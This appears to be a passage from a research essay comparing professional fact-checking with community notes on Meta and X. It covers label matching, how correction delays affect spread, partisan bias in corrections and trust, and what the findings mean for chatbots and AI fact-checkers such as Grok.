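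Mündges counts 49.34 million labeled items in Meta's European reports for all of 2025 and compares them with the 50,000 or so notes that Meta's American contributors had produced in about a year and a half. The ratio is nearly a thousand to one, but the two figures measure different things. The European figure is the number of labeled posts, including every copy the software found, while the American figure is the number of notes, each of which can appear on several posts.

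Mündges says that each copy of a post has to go through the whole process of writing and rating again. Meta describes a less laborious process, in which its software looks for identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, asks contributors whether the note belongs on them too, and adds it if enough agree. The total of 50,000 would be the same however many copies the notes reached this way.

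Comparing notes with articles is fairer, since each is one correction before any copying. Meta's European partners supplied about 20,000 articles a month for Facebook in late 2025, while American volunteers had about 3,000 notes published a month across three apps, which lowers the ratio to roughly seven to one. That ratio is approximate, because fact-checkers in different European countries may write separate articles about the same claim, and the volunteers were only getting started. The comparison also leaves out the number of false posts in circulation, so it doesn't show which system corrects a larger share of them.

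The distinction also helps explain Meta's reply to Indicator. Fifty thousand notes in a year and a half is fewer than 100 a day. If the old American program had labeled copies on anything like the European scale of about 135,000 items a day in 2025, the notes could not have doubled its total unless they also appeared on a very large number of copies. Meta probably compared notes with fact-checkers' original ratings and left out the copies.

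### Where matching fails

Matching can miss copies that a reader would recognise. In a test described in CJR's *Five Days of Facebook Fact-Checking* (2020), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center took over seventy claims that Facebook's ten American partners had debunked between 1 and 5 October 2020, when Donald Trump was ill with COVID-19. They searched Facebook and Instagram for posts repeating these claims and found more than 1,100, fewer than half of which had a label.

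The software missed some copies because of trivial differences. Facebook had labeled two of 23 copies of a meme about a murdered teenager in Chicago, and those two had a white border on one side that the others lacked. More than 60% of 51 posts about a non-existent scene from "The Simpsons" had no label. The unlabeled versions included a cropped image, a screenshot and one with an added sticker. A meme that listed states without mask rules went unlabeled when "WY" was changed to "Wyoming".

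Debunked claims could also go unlabeled when they appeared in another format. Fact-checkers had debunked a meme that credited the drug hydroxychloroquine for Uganda's low number of COVID-19 deaths, and Facebook labeled or removed every copy that the researchers found. An article with the same argument had over 50,000 interactions on Facebook and no label.

The researchers searched by hand, could see only public posts and aimed for about twenty examples of each claim, so their result is not an estimate for Facebook as a whole. The campaign group Avaaz found something similar in 2021, when 63% of the 51 copies and slightly altered versions of debunked claims it examined had no label. Software for comparing images and text has improved greatly since then, so these rates should not be taken as current, but the studies still show what kinds of change a matching system has to handle.

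Poor matching also reduces coverage, because fact-checkers spend time attaching old fact-checks to new posts when they could be checking claims that nobody has checked. CJR reports that one of Facebook's partners employed someone to do this matching, and that another often spent a day a week on it.

### Who sees the correction

A fact-check published only on a fact-checker's website needs people to share it. For the 63 narratives with a fact-check, Wack and colleagues found 12,510 Twitter posts that linked to one and 1,045,373 that did not, so posts with links made up less than 1.2% of the conversation. For right-leaning narratives, the links also circulated largely outside the group that posted most about them. Right-leaning users wrote 74% of the posts about these narratives, but left-leaning users wrote 80% of the posts that linked to fact-checks of them.

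The count measures posts rather than views, and one link from a popular account could reach more people than a thousand obscure posts. It also omits users who corrected a rumour in their own words. But evidence on what people read is equally discouraging. Guess and colleagues, cited by Wack and colleagues, studied website visits during the 2016 American election and found that fewer than 3% of people exposed to an article containing misinformation also read the corresponding fact-check.

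Labels largely remove this obstacle by attaching the correction to the false post. Anyone who sees the post after the label appears can see the label too. People who saw it earlier are harder to reach. Meta notifies some of those who had reposted it, commented on it or requested a note, but usually not those who only read it.

Meta's most impressive figure for community notes, reported by Mündges, is that more than 200 million people in the United States saw one in July 2026. He objects that the text is small and partly hidden behind a link, so many of them may not have read it. The figure also counts people rather than exposures to false posts, so someone who saw one note and forty uncorrected falsehoods counts the same as someone who saw one falsehood with its note. To estimate the share of exposures that notes correct, researchers would need to know how many people saw each false post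 before its note appeared, and how many saw false posts that never got one.

### Correcting a claim instead of an answer

Meta generally does not label a post that merely makes a claim similar to one that fact-checkers have rated, because a small change in wording can make a false claim true. This caution is workable on social media because a great deal of false content consists of exact or nearly exact copies. It is not workable for an AI developer, because if a thousand people ask a chatbot about one false claim in different words, it may generate a thousand different answers that all repeat the claim. Correcting one answer helps only one person, so the correction has to apply to the claim however people ask about it.

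Only some of the evidence about posts applies to chatbots. The 1.2% figure does not, because it reflects how rarely people share links to fact-checks, while a chatbot can include the correction in its answer. The coverage figure is more relevant, because however well a system matches questions to existing fact-checks, it will find nothing for a rumour that no one has checked. Wack and colleagues found no qualifying fact-check for more than half of the rumours they studied.

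Today's language models are good at matching sentences that mean the same thing in different words, so "WY" and "Wyoming" should no longer cause trouble. The greater danger now is that a system will treat a false claim and a true one as the same. For example, reordering the list of states leaves the claim false, but removing the one state that did have a mask rule would make it true.

Another of the Tow Center's cases involved nine military ballots discarded in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. A temporary worker had thrown them away, apparently by accident. The claim that postal workers hostile to Republicans had done it was false. A correction attached to the topic of "discarded ballots in Luzerne County", rather than to that claim, could lead a chatbot to deny that the ballots were discarded at all.

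Old footage is a harder test because the picture stays the same while the claim about it changes. Suppose a clip of a flooded bridge is circulating as today's news, and a fact-checker establishes that it dates from 2021.

| Post or question | Should the correction apply? |
|---|---|
| The old clip with the caption "This is happening right now" | Yes |
| The old clip with the question "Is my road home under water?" | Yes, although the wording is entirely different |
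| The old clip with the caption "The flood of 2021" | No, because the caption is true |
| New footage of the same bridge, flooded again today | No, because the flood is real |

Software that matches only the footage would wrongly label the accurate caption about 2021, and software that matches only the wording would miss the driver's question. Software that matches the subject might mislabel today's flood as an old video, much as the AI-written note on X misdated MSNBC's footage of a Boston protest to 2017.

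A correction that has to serve many answers therefore needs more than a verdict of "False." The fact-checker would also need to record which clip the verdict concerns, the date and place people claim for it, the correct date and place, and when the check was done. A system could then compare each new question with the exact claim that the fact-checker disproved.

Meta guards against bad matches by asking contributors to its notes system whether a note fits the other posts. Nobody can do that for each private chatbot answer, but people can test the matching beforehand with paraphrases of a false claim and with true claims that resemble it. Testing with true claims is essential because it measures how often the system applies a correction by mistake. Suppose that on the day of the new flood, 1,000 people ask about the old clip and 9,000 ask about the real flood. If the system applies the correction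 to 95% of those asking about the clip and mistakenly to 5% of those asking about the real flood, it correctly informs 950 people and misinforms 450. A developer that reported only the reach of its corrections would count all 1,400 as successes.

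## Speed: what a late correction can still change

A label on a post can influence only people who see the post after the label appears. Its total effect depends on how much it discourages later sharing and how much sharing was still to come. Researchers have reported reductions in sharing ranging from more than 60% to none detectable, largely because some measured only sharing after the label appeared and others measured all sharing of the post.

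### Before and after the note appears

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected minute-by-minute repost counts for English-language posts on X for which contributors had proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They matched posts whose notes X had displayed with similar posts whose notes had stayed hidden, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time of display. This difference-in-differences design accounts for the fact that posts get fewer reposts as they age. According to JLU Giessen's summary of the published version, the sample contained 237,180 posts with more than 431 million reposts, and the average reduction in reposts after display was 61.2%.

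The effect on a post's total spread follows from a simple relation:

share of spread averted = reduction after display × share of spread still to come

Suppose a false post would collect 1,000 reposts without a note. If a note appears after 800 reposts, it prevents about 122 of the remaining 200, or 12% of the total. If it appears after 500, it prevents about 306 of the remaining 500, or 31% of the total. Even a note that stopped all further sharing could prevent only 20% of the reposts if it appeared after 800.

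Half of the displayed notes appeared more than 18.1 hours after the post. Posts that received notes took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. If the number of reposts still to come kept halving every 6.25 hours, a note would prevent 31% of all reposts if it appeared after 6.25 hours, 15% after 12.5 hours and 8% after 18.75 hours.

Real posts do not fade so regularly, and a team led from the University of Washington found that somewhat more sharing was still to come. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023, recording reposts, likes, replies and views every five minutes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes X never displayed.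 They chose the weights so that the control's engagement closely matched the real post's until the note appeared, and treated any later gap as the note's effect.

In the 48 hours after notes were attached, the posts received 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than their controls. Measured from the time of posting, the reductions were 11.6% and 13.3%. Dividing 11.6 by 46.1 shows that about a quarter of all reposts were still to come when the notes appeared.

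The gap between 61.2% and 46.1% is mostly due to the different periods studied. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by only 24.5% in the first month after X made notes public, but by 70.5% after 21 months. For the months that the Washington team studied, an earlier analysis by Chuai's group estimated reductions of 45.6% to 55.2%. It is reassuring that two different methods agree. Both compare posts that received notes with posts whose notes failed, and the second group may have been less clearly false. But Slaughter and colleagues got similar results when they compared only with posts whose notes had nearly succeeded.

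They also divided the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear. In the table, the share of reposts still to come when the note appeared is the reduction in total reposts divided by the reduction in later reposts.

| Time from post to note | Reduction in later reposts | Share of reposts still to come | Reduction in total reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
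| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

Late notes have less sharing left to prevent, and they prevent a smaller proportion of it. Chuai and colleagues found the same pattern. Notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post reduced later reposts by 68.0%, and those that took 20 to 24 hours reduced them by 46.1%. Applying the average reduction of 61.2% to the few reposts still to come therefore overstates the effect of a very late note. The groups may also differ in other ways, so the table does not prove that the slowest notes would have worked as well as the fastest if they had appeared sooner.

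Notes had much less effect on views, which fell by 13.5% after display and by 5.5% overall, or about 160,000 out of 2.89 million for the average post. X says that a note does not affect how it displays the post, so views probably fell because fewer people shared the post. For the slowest quarter of notes, views after display rose by 13.6% and replies by 27.0%, although likes fell. A note on a post that people have stopped sharing may draw new attention to it.

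Notes also shortened the chains of reposts by more than the drop in the number of reposts would explain. This suggests that a note discourages strangers who see a post through others from reposting it more than it discourages the author's own followers.

### Effects on a whole program or a whole story

In an earlier study of X, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024) found no clear benefit. They did not have repost counts over time, so they compared the final repost totals of posts written before and after X made notes visible, first to American users in October 2022 and then worldwide that December.

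The researchers found no evidence that the notes had an effect. After the American launch, misleading posts with a displayed note had 35.5% fewer reposts relative to those without one. But posts that note writers had judged accurate, which carried no visible note, showed a similar fall of 39.5%, so something else about the platform or the choice of posts had probably changed.

That result is compatible with a small effect. If notes cut later reposts by 24.5% in the first month and a quarter of reposts were still to come, they would have reduced the total by about 6%. The study could hardly have detected a reduction that small, since the margin of error around its estimate of 35.5% ran from 11.4% to 53.1%. Notes were also slower then, taking an average of 2.85 days to appear in the first two months. The fastest in the whole dataset took 80 minutes.

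The best evidence on professional fact-checks comes from the French news agency AFP. In *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues (2025) recorded the stories that AFP's fact-checkers proposed at their daily editorial meetings between December 2021 and June 2023. According to Indicator, one of the researchers worked at AFP as a fact-checker throughout the study and collected data on 944 false narratives. The fact-checkers investigated some of these and left others unchecked because they could not find definitive evidence or did not have time.

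Cagé and colleagues compared the two groups and found that a fact-check reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by about 8%. The whole effect came from stories that fact-checkers rated False. The comparison is good because experienced editors had considered every story worth discussing. It is most convincing for the stories they dropped for lack of time. It is weaker for any they dropped because nobody could disprove the claim, since such a claim may spread differently from one with an obvious rebuttal. Other Facebook partners may also have checked some of the stories AFP left aside, which would make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

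The 8% is compatible with the figures of 46% and 61%, which describe what happens to one post once it has a note. A story spreads through many posts, and Facebook's software does not label all of them. Some also circulate widely before the fact-checker has finished. If Facebook's 2018 figure of an 80% cut in future views is right, and only a tenth of a story's circulation takes place on posts that already have a label, the story's total circulation would fall by 8%. Nobody has published that share, but slow fact-checks and missed copies make a tenth plausible. In that case, stronger labels would help little because views of labeled posts already fall by 80%, but labeling more copies earlier could help a great deal.

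A correction can also lead the author to delete the post, which ends its spread. Cagé and colleagues found that publishing a fact-check more than doubled deletions of posts about the story. On X, JLU Giessen reports that a displayed note raised the likelihood of deletion by 94.3%. In the study's 2024 version, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of those without, so most posts stayed up even with a note. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* reports a smaller increase of 32% from another study of X.

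Cazzamatta (2026), in *From moderation to chaos*, examined 2,053 articles by Meta's fact-checking partners in Europe and Latin America. About 30% of the false content they covered had later disappeared from Facebook, but Cazzamatta could not tell whether Facebook or the people who posted it had removed it. Cagé and colleagues interpret the additional deletions in their data as a response by users.

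### Why published delays differ

Published figures for how long a community note takes to appear range from about six hours to two weeks. Much of this variation comes from whether the figure is a median or a mean. In the repost study by Chuai and colleagues, the median delay was 18.1 hours but the mean was 61.4 hours, because a few notes appeared very late. If nine notes appear after 18 hours and a tenth after 133 days, the mean is two weeks but the median is 18 hours, which better describes the typical note.

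Researchers also measure delay from different starting points. Purnell found medians of about six hours for AI and human notes, measured from a note's submission to its first verdict, which may be "not helpful". These medians exclude notes that never reached a verdict, as well as the time spent noticing the post and writing the note. Comparing Purnell's six hours with the 18.1 hours in the earlier study would therefore wrongly suggest that notes had become three times as fast.

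Some of the differences are real. The mean time from post to displayed note fell from 2.85 days to 2.23 after the worldwide launch in December 2022, and AI writers have since shortened the wait for a first draft. Language may matter too, although the Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) found a median delay of 19 hours for German notes, close to the English figure. Professional fact-checks can take longer. Wack and colleagues found a median of four days for rumours about the 2022 American midterms.

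Most of the wait for a note on X seems to be the time needed to write a sourced correction and establish that people with different views accept it. Very little seems to come from a failure to notice the error. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites Zhang and colleagues' study of over 2.2 million posts, in which 99.3% of the misleading ones received a reply disputing them within two hours, while a note took 24.29 hours on average. A reply may be wrong, though, and readers have to find it among all the others.

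These measurements cover only corrections that eventually appeared, so the median of 18.1 hours doesn't measure the wait on a typical false post, which may never get a note.

### Whether authors change after a correction

A late correction might still be worthwhile if it made the author more careful next time, but the evidence on this conflicts. Cagé and colleagues found that Facebook users whose posts appeared in fact-checked stories became less likely to share misinformation afterwards. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, found no such improvement on X.

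The X study, first released in August 2026, compared authors whose posts received displayed notes with authors of similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. It covered 19,854 accounts and nearly 12 million original posts, written in the four weeks before and after each correction. Authors' posting volume hardly changed after a first correction, with an estimated difference of −0.1% (margin of error −2.7% to +2.6%).

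The researchers then used a GPT model to classify posts as misleading or not. In the four days after a correction, authors wrote an estimated 3.8% more misleading posts than the comparison group, but the margin of error (−0.7% to +8.4%) included zero. A meaningful drop in misleading posts in those four days is therefore unlikely, unless the GPT model's errors hid it.

The most misleading quarter of authors posted 10.2% more after a correction. They also published 8.3% more misleading posts over four weeks, though this result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The proportion of their posts that were misleading did not detectably change, so they seem to have posted more of everything. The researchers suggest that some authors react defensively to public correction, but they could not observe whether authors had read the notes.

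The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. Facebook penalized pages that repeatedly shared content rated False, which gave pages that depended on advertising income a financial reason to be careful. A note on X carried no such penalty. Fear of penalties might explain the improvement on Facebook, but neither study separates the effect of a penalty from the effect of the correction itself.

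The studies also measured different behavior. Cagé and colleagues looked at whether users shared misinformation, while the X study counted only original posts, not reposts or replies. Someone who stopped reposting dubious stories but kept writing as before would count as improved in the first study and unchanged in the second. Leaving out reposts could also hide harm. The X study cites an earlier field experiment in which researchers directly corrected users who had shared false political news. Those users' reposts became lower in quality, more partisan and more toxic, while their original posts did not change.

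The X study excluded accounts that had been suspended, deleted or made private by the time of data collection, so it would have missed any persistent offenders whom corrections drove off the platform. On balance, the evidence gives platforms little reason to expect that notes alone will change authors' habits, though the Facebook result leaves open the possibility that corrections combined with consequences do.

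### Late corrections in AI models

Delay also reduces the benefit of correcting a chatbot, with questions taking the place of reposts. The share of false answers a correction prevents is the reduction in false answers once it takes effect, multiplied by the share of questions still to come. On X, the equivalent share shrinks within hours. Chuai, Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that half of a post's views occur within about 80 minutes. For a chatbot, it may shrink much more slowly, because people can ask about a claim long after any particular post has stopped circulating.

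Suppose people ask a chatbot about a false claim 10,000 times over three years, 4,000 of them in the first two days. A correction that takes effect at the end of the second day and prevents 61.2% of the false answers from then on would avert 37% of the total. On X, notes that appeared between 23 and 47 hours after the post averted 4.3% of reposts. The 61.2% figure is borrowed from X only to isolate the effect of timing, since a correction in a model might work much better or much worse.

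This argument relies on an assumed figure, the 6,000 later questions in the example, because no AI company appears to have published data on how questions about a false claim are distributed over time. If 95% of the questions arrived in the first two days, the same correction would avert only 3%. Developers could settle this by counting the weekly questions about a sample of fact-checked claims, without publishing any conversations.

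How much a late correction can still change probably depends on the claim. People frightened by the rumour of a second attack in New Orleans needed an answer that day, and few would ask about it a year later. But someone might ask at any time whether nicotine cures neurological disorders, and a clip of an old flood can circulate again whenever there is a new flood. A fact-check of a lasting or recurring claim could be worth adding to a model even if it took weeks to write, although a platform would gain almost nothing by attaching it to the original post that late.

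The first hours are the exception, because no fact-check exists yet for a chatbot to use. Someone deciding whether to leave home isn't helped by a better answer a week later. For such urgent questions, the developer has to decide in advance how the model should respond to claims nobody has checked yet.

A person who is corrected may become more careful to protect a reputation or an income, but correcting one chatbot answer leaves the next one unchanged. Human authors still affect what a model retrieves. When an author deletes a false post, search engines will eventually stop returning it, but copies can remain, and an author who keeps publishing will add new false pages for the model to find.

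## Perceived partisanship: who gets corrected and who trusts the correction

Even a prompt correction may not persuade a reader who thinks its author favours the other side. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who owns X, both defended the move away from professional fact-checkers by saying the fact-checkers were biased against Republicans (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*). "Bias" can mean three things here. Fact-checkers may be biased in choosing claims, examining one side's falsehoods more readily than the other's. They may be biased in their verdicts, judging equally false claims differently depending on who made them. Or people may believe that fact-checkers are biased in one of these ways, whether or not they are.

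Suppose supporters of party A and party B each spread 100 equally serious false claims. One fact-checker examines 60 of A's claims and 20 of B's and correctly rates all 80 False. It is biased in which claims it checks but not in its verdicts. A second picks 40 claims from each side at random but rates A's False and B's Missing Context, so only its verdicts are biased. A third picks claims at random and rates them all correctly, but A's supporters still consider its work slanted because a politician they trust told them so. A real bias can also go unnoticed, because readers of the first fact-checker see 80 accurate articles but no list of the 120 claims it didn't check.

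### The argument from unequal correction

The usual case against fact-checkers and platforms has two premises and a conclusion:

1. They correct or penalize Republicans more often than Democrats.
2. If they treated the parties equally, they would correct both equally often.
3. Therefore they are biased against Republicans.

The evidence supports the first premise. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half for Donald Trump and half for Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. Suspension is harsher than a fact-check, and Twitter could suspend people for many reasons, but fact-checks show a gap too. Of the 2022 midterm rumours that Wack and colleagues studied, fact-checkers covered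 59 of 113 right-leaning ones (52%) and four of 19 left-leaning ones (21%).

The second premise holds only if both sides share falsehoods equally often. If A's supporters share 200 false posts and B's share 100, a fact-checker who catches half of each will correct A's supporters twice as often without favouring anyone. Mosleh's team found that in the month before the election, the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as the Biden group.

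That finding depends on who decides which sites are low-quality. The researchers asked eight professional fact-checkers to rate 60 sites, but they also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced by party. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that the pattern remained when they used only the Republicans' ratings. Mosleh's team concludes that unequal penalties are not by themselves evidence of bias, though it doesn't claim to have ruled out bias by the platforms.

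Community notes provide another test, because X publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. Renault and colleagues examined 218,382 notes proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. Republicans had written 13,658 of the posts whose notes were approved, and Democrats 5,911, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The researchers inferred each author's party mainly from the accounts that person followed. Depending on the method, the ratio could be as low as 1.7 to 1.

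Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts on X, so the number of posts doesn't explain the gap. Democratic contributors' eagerness to correct Republicans can't easily explain all of it either. Contributors proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, and raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts against 6.8% of those on Democratic posts, a rate about 1.5 times as high. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.3. Even if partisanship explained all of the difference in proposed notes, the difference in approval rates would remain. Notes written out of hostility should also fail more often, as most did on posts from Biden's account, where raters approved 13 of the 1,011 notes proposed.

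### Whether the choice of claims is slanted

Critics can reply that a higher count of corrections shows only who gets caught. Science 2.0's *Social Media Savvy Democrats Request Community Notes On Twitter Twice As Often* makes this point. A stronger version of the objection concerns which topics get checked. Suppose the supporters of parties A and B each share 200 falsehoods. A's supporters share 150 about elections and 50 about the economy, and B's share the reverse. A fact-checker who covers only elections will correct A's supporters three times as often as B's, even though every verdict is right and both sides are equally unreliable.

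The approved notes don't fit this explanation well, because Republicans had written most of the corrected posts on every broad topic, from 63.7% on the economy to 81.9% on health. But a topic such as health contains thousands of claims, and contributors could still be more alert to those from one side, which the vote cannot correct.

The ratings of news sites have a different weakness. They score the outlet rather than the story, so sharing a true article from a distrusted site counts against the user. People may also distrust a site only because they have never heard of it. Using Republican raters removes the suspicion that liberals drew up the ranking, but the researchers still chose the 60 sites. The period studied also matters. Reason suggests that Democrats had their own dubious stories to share after losing in 2016, although Mosleh's team found similar patterns in seven other datasets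 covering 2016 to 2023.

The best direct evidence on how professionals choose claims comes from the study by Wack and colleagues, in which fact-checkers covered 52% of right-leaning rumours and 21% of left-leaning ones. Part of this gap reflects the types of claim that fact-checkers prefer. At the higher rate, they would have checked about ten of the 19 left-leaning rumours instead of four, so the dispute is over roughly six rumours. It is reasonable for fact-checkers to prefer claims they can disprove, but this can still leave one party's rumours unchecked more often. A supporter of the other party would be right to call the result uneven, even though nobody intended it.

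Verdicts are easier to compare, because two people can judge the same post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that human fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts. That leaves plenty of room for judgment, and therefore for bias, in close cases. Even high agreement wouldn't have ruled out bias, since fact-checkers with the same politics might make the same mistakes, so agreement with outsiders is more informative. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, cite research finding that small, varied groups of ordinary people were about as precise as professionals at identifying misinformation. They also cite a comparison in Taiwan in which crowd-written and professional fact-checks largely agreed.

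Unequal correction rates alone are therefore not proof of bias, but fact-checkers could still be biased. If an even-handed process would flag Republicans 2.3 times as often as Democrats, and fact-checkers flagged them four times as often, the difference would still need explaining. Researchers could look for such a difference by having fact-checkers and politically mixed groups rate the same random sample of posts.

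### What people say they trust

Perceptions of bias also differ by party. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) cites an older survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults said that fact-checkers were biased. Most fact-checkers come from journalism, and trust in journalists shows a similar divide. In a December 2025 Pew survey, 61% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans had confidence that journalists act in the public's interest (*Majority of Americans have low confidence in journalists*, 2026). The gap has narrowed somewhat since 2020.

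British opinion divides less neatly between left and right. Focaldata's *Misinformation in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,326 people, of whom only a quarter thought that fact-checkers flag information fairly. Another 31% said that fact-checkers flag more misinformation from one side, and 18% said that they serve whoever is in power. Distrust was highest among supporters of Reform UK, on the right, and the Greens, on the left. Correcting one of these groups more often to win over the other would not address the complaint that fact-checkers serve those in power.

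People who distrust fact-checkers may still support fact-checking. In a poll described in Boston University's *Across parties, Americans accept removal of false health info*, 63% of Americans found it acceptable for independent organisations to verify social media posts about public health. Drolsbach and colleagues also cite evidence that fact-checks influence people who distrust fact-checkers, though less than they influence others.

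The newest American figures come from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), for which pollsters asked 1,036 adults in July and August 2026 how likely they were to consider information factual if it had certain characteristics. The table shows the share who answered "extremely" or "very" likely.

| Characteristic of the information | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| It has data behind it | 60% |
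| Scientists have verified it | 49% |
| It comes from a nonpartisan source | 39% |
| The media have verified it | 17% |
| An AI bot or agent has verified it | 9% |

In the same survey, 71% said it was important that information came with an explanation of how it was gathered. Only 21% said it was important that they agreed with the information. People may misjudge their own habits, so it helps to watch how they react to actual corrections.

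### Explanations earn more trust than verdicts

Drolsbach and colleagues showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts from X, half of them misleading, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first group saw no corrections. The second saw a flag on each misleading post, attributed to expert fact-checkers, and the third saw the same flag attributed to community fact-checkers. The fourth saw real community notes, which explained what was wrong but carried no flag. Everyone who saw corrections rated how much they trusted them, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

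Trust averaged 63 for notes, 59 for expert flags and 57 for community flags. Community flags scored slightly below expert flags, which suggests that notes did not gain trust simply because people trust fellow users more than experts. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that notes gained trust mainly because they gave explanations. In a further experiment with 675 people, combining the community flag with a note raised trust by 5.4 points overall, and by 6.7 points among Trump supporters, compared with the flag alone in the first experiment. These estimates are less secure than the main result because they compare people from two separate experiments.

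Politics still affected the ratings. Biden supporters gave notes an average of 68, compared with 58 from Trump supporters. People on both sides also trusted corrections less when the misleading post suited their own politics. When Trump supporters read a correction of a pro-Trump post, replacing an expert flag with a note raised the average rating by only 2.3 points.

The experiment had no group that saw an explanation written by professionals, so it can't show whether readers would trust a fact-checker's reasons as much as a volunteer's. X users with different views had also already approved each note, so explanations that nobody has screened this way might do worse.

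### The share of trust that notes borrow

Notes and professional fact-checks are less separate than the experiment's labels imply. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) analysed 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that raters found helpful and 1% among those they found unhelpful. Notes on posts about conspiracy theories or other broad narratives were twice as likely to cite a fact-check as another kind of source. This makes sense, since a volunteer can give the date of an old photograph in a short note but can't refute a conspiracy theory in one.

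Maldita's *Faster, trusted, and more useful* (2025) covers almost 1.2 million notes on X from 2024, in all languages. Maldita is a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an obvious interest in the result. It counted only links to accredited fact-checkers and found them in 3.7% of notes, which made fact-checkers the third most cited source after X itself and Wikipedia. X showed 12% of the notes that cited fact-checkers, compared with 8.3% of all notes.

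By these figures, about 5% of the notes X showed in 2024 cited an accredited fact-checker (3.7% × 12 ÷ 8.3). That share is too small to support Borenstein and colleagues' conclusion that good notes cannot exist without professional fact-checking. Some of the other notes may depend on fact-checkers indirectly, for example through a news report that drew on their work. Notes also seem to depend on fact-checkers most when the claims take the most research, so losing fact-checkers could do more damage than one would expect from the 5% figure.

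A link to a fact-check can make a note more credible to some readers and less credible to others. Borenstein and colleagues compared the ratings of notes with and without such links. Raters were more likely to praise the sources of notes that linked to fact-checks, but also more likely to call those sources missing or unreliable.

### Grok as the fact-checker

Many X users now ask an AI model about a post by tagging Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, which replies in public. Renault and colleagues collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service with its own X account, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

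Grok's advantage is speed. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 29,294 posts that someone had asked Grok about. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. Contributors had written no note at all on 84.4% of the posts. X displayed notes on 968, or about one in thirty, a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The difference in speed is real, although the comparison favors Grok because the sample contains only posts that someone had asked it about.

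People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. This matches the result from community notes, but it is not fully independent confirmation because the models may have learned from the same news outlets and fact-checks that critics consider slanted.

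On the sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched them 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time, so Grok was about ten points below the human level. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's API did better, and their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the agreement between humans. This suggests that the way a company sets up its public bot can matter as much as the model. The two bots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts they both rated, so a user who disliked one bot's answer had a fair chance of getting a different one from the other. These results describe the models of 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

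Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by AI made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. However, when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen when they knew it came from Perplexity. They therefore seem to have been reacting to what they associated with Grok, such as its owner, rather than to AI in general.

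Grok's reputation may not match its answers. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans assessed how the main models of summer 2025 answered contentious political questions. They judged Grok the most left-wing, and even Democrats thought almost all the models leaned left. Yet Republicans preferred to ask Grok for fact-checks.

The growth of AI fact-checking could also reduce the number of corrections that people on both sides have approved. Zhou and Hou found that requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trends in the three months after Grok's launch on X, according to Indicator. Other changes at X in those months could have contributed.

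### Reasons and names in a model's answer

The results from posts give developers a good reason to have a chatbot explain a correction instead of only announcing a verdict. Suppose a user asks about the clip of a flooded bridge that is really from 2021. If the chatbot answers "Fact-checkers rate this false," the user has to trust people whom many distrust. If it says that the clip appeared online in 2021 and links to the original upload, the user can check the claim without trusting anyone's politics. The trust ratings that Drolsbach and colleagues collected and the AP-NORC survey both lend some support to explaining corrections, though neither tested chatbot answers.

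A model can explain a wrong verdict as fluently as a right one. The experiment on notes could not reveal this risk because all its corrections were right. In an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines but did not make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones. When it mislabeled true headlines as false, participants believed them less. Explanations are most useful when they point to something the user can check, since a persuasive but wrong explanation may do more harm than a wrong label.

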